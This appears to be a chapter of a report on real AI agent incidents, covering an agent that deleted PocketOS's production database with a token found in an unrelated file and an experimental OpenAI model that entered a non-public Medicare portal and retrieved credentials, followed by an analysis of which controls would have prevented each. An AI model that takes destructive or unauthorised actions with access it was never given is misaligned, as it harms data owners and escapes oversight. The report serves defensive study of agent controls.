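*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by Jer Crane, describes a real incident that closely resembles the example of the disk agent that finds an old cloud key in a deployment script. It happened at Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and payments. The coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

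According to a summary on bubbles.town, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's systems. It searched for the token it needed and found one in a file unrelated to the task. The token was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, in production as well as staging, and required no confirmation. A single call deleted the production database in nine seconds, along with the volume's backups, which Railway kept on the volume itself.

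An AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database using a token that the company hadn't realised allowed this, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"*. The call was made under PocketOS's own identity, so Railway's log would presumably show a valid customer token and nothing about an agent.

The disruption lasted about 30 hours. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, helped restore the data within an hour of joining the public discussion of Crane's post, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), which also gave an estimate of weeks for a full reconstruction. The Verge says only that the data was eventually recovered. Either way, Railway must still have had a copy that PocketOS couldn't reach by itself.

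Most of this account comes from Crane, who blames his suppliers. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) quotes him on "systemic failures", but the token was in one of his company's own files. The Verge also warns that some details come from the chatbot's description of its own actions. The deletion and the recovery seem well enough established to use, but the agent's reasons do not.

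### The Medicare statistics portal, June 2026

The third agent was an experimental, internal-only model that OpenAI was training and evaluating without the full safeguards of its public products. It wasn't doing operations work, and the organisation it affected had never given it any access. One of its tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities, using published statistics. The model had trouble finding the figures and tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, but failed. It then found a way into the non-public part of the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, operates this service.

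On 28 September, OpenAI acknowledged in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it had not authorised the access. The model ran commands, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files, according to details quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI and the government say they have found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. Officials also say the portal is separate from the systems that handle personal claims, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

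This incident has the clearest timeline of the three because of documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November. Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent enters the service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
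| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Services Australia's staff start work on the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and inform the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it | 97 |

OpenAI sent notification of the access 83 days after it happened, in either American or Australian time. News reports, such as TechRadar's *This situation is obviously unacceptable*, usually give the delay as 84 days because they count from the American date of the access to the Australian date of the email. OpenAI was responsible for the whole delay, including the 29 days after its own staff had recorded the incident. It sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the message waited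 another day and a half.

The content of the notice also changed. The email of 10 September said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but the statement of 28 September said the model had retrieved some. An organisation that receives such a notice should change every credential the agent could have reached, even if the notice reports no evidence of access. The email also mentioned a small test file that the model had created. OpenAI's first public account left this out, so when Albanese said the agent had written files, Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) called the claim uncorroborated.

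OpenAI's logs made the reconstruction possible. Nobody on the Australian side noticed the access, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The answer isn't public, as the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review on 10 November but didn't release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent deleted anything, so recovery meant blocking the way it got in. Services Australia was working on that by 14 September, but it's unclear when it finished.

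Whether anyone broke the law is also unsettled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law. The Australian Federal Police made the narrower claim that they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### Controls present and missing

The table has an entry for each control in each incident. Plain text gives what the reports establish or suggest about the control. Italics mark untested inferences about how a properly working version would probably have affected the incident. The last two rows cover ordinary precautions that affected the outcome.

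| Control | Replit | PocketOS | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaulting | Unknown. *No effect, because the agent used access it already had* | Absent for this token, which was readable in a file. *Prevented* | Incomplete, since the agent retrieved credentials. *Limited any later misuse* |
| Brokering | None reported. *Prevented, if the broker refused deletions during the freeze* | Absent: the agent called Railway directly. *Prevented, if the token was useless without the broker* | Too permissive: the agent had live internet access. *Prevented* |
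| Least privilege | Absent: a development agent could delete live data. *Prevented* | Absent: a token for domains could delete volumes. *Prevented* | Unclear on the server. *Limited what the agent could read and write* |
| Approval | A written instruction only. *Possibly prevented* | Absent: the call needed no confirmation. *Possibly prevented* | None reported. *Little effect at the scale of a training run* |
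| Recording | Present as a chat log. *Only documented* | Present, at least as the agent's own account. *Only documented* | Present at OpenAI. *Only documented* |
| Review | After the loss. *Only documented* | After the loss. *Only documented* | Present, but 54 days late. *Limited, if live* |
| Separate test environment | Apparently absent. *Prevented* | Present, but the token worked in production too. *Prevented, if no such token was in reach* | Not relevant |
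| Separate backups | A restorable copy existed, and it limited the harm | Absent from PocketOS's control: recent backups were on the same volume. *Limited the outage* | Not relevant |

Least privilege works well in these cases partly because they were easy. Neither coding task required the agent to delete a production database, so a rule against it would not have interfered with the work. The disk agent would need a rule that separates expired archive rows from rows the accountants still need, which is much harder to write.

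Approval is rated only "possibly" because it relies on the person reading the prompt to notice the danger, and most of Anthropic's paid testers let a plainly dangerous command through. Crane might have stopped a request labelled "delete production volume and all backups", but he might also have approved one labelled "fix credential mismatch in staging".

Live review couldn't have prevented the harm to PocketOS, because a single call caused it and a monitor that needed even a few seconds to raise an alarm would have been too late. In the Medicare case, the agent took a series of steps, so a monitor would have had a chance to interrupt it. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and paged its staff for urgent review, but this is the company's claim about its own system. OpenAI has also blocked live internet access in these research environments and serves stored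 copies of web pages instead. This is a more dependable safeguard because it prevents the model from sending requests to a live government server, however the model interprets its task.

Storing the agent's own credentials in a vault would not have been enough at PocketOS, because the token belonged to an unrelated job. In the same period, OpenAI's agents similarly found an exposed access key and used it to query a reporting system at Victoria's health department. Before letting the disk agent onto a machine, the shop should therefore search that machine for keys as an agent would and revoke any it finds.

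The damage from the two deletions depended on the backups. Lemkin needed a rollback, and PocketOS needed help from its supplier. The shop should keep its database backups in a separate cloud account that neither the disk agent nor its broker can access, and its staff should practise restoring them. Huber shouldn't have to rely on an agent to know whether a deletion can be reversed.

### The limits of incident evidence

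Lemkin and Crane publicized their own cases, and Crane's post drew 4.5 million views, according to ChatAI. A company that restores a database table from the previous night's backup has little reason to tell anyone. Published incidents are therefore more likely to involve large losses and angry owners.

Reported incidents also lean towards damage that people notice. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but unauthorised reading may leave no visible sign. OpenAI discovered the Medicare access only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face had prompted it to search its old logs. Infobae's *OpenAI notificó a más de 100 organizaciones sobre la actividad maliciosa* (2026) reports that the search covered about 50 petabytes, used nearly 7,000 processors and cost more than half a million dollars a day. Few organisations could search their agents' past activity on that scale.

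By 26 September, the search had led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organisations. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About 'Misaligned' AI Model Activity* reports that a notice doesn't mean a model compromised a system or read private data, and that OpenAI generally withholds the recipients' names. The Australian cases are the most detailed that OpenAI had published by then, so they may differ from the rest in ways that nobody outside OpenAI can check.

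Cases in which controls worked are even harder to find in the public record. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare blocked the agent's attempts to get past its access controls, but outsiders know this only because the agent then got into a different service.

Incidents alone also can't show which missing control mattered. Suppose nine in ten companies that use agents lack a certain control, and that the control is useless. If three incidents were chosen at random, there would be a 73 percent chance that all three companies lacked it (0.9³ ≈ 0.73). The firmer judgements in the table are instead based on how the controls work. For example, a token without the right to delete volumes can't delete one. Where a control's effect depends on people, as with approval, three incidents provide almost no evidence of how often it works.

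Summaries of these incidents can introduce errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, refers to permanent data loss, although Lemkin recovered his data. ChatAI and *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (Cybersecurity News, 2026) both date the PocketOS deletion to Friday, 25 April 2026, but the 25th was a Saturday. Crane's account, published that day, places the deletion on the previous afternoon, Friday the 24th. Anyone who counts incidents from such summaries should check them against the first-hand accounts.

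Reporting rules may improve the evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify a victim, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, and the government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make reports compulsory. These reports would count only failures, so to estimate how often a control works, companies would also have to publish how many sessions their agents ran and how many harmful actions the control blocked.
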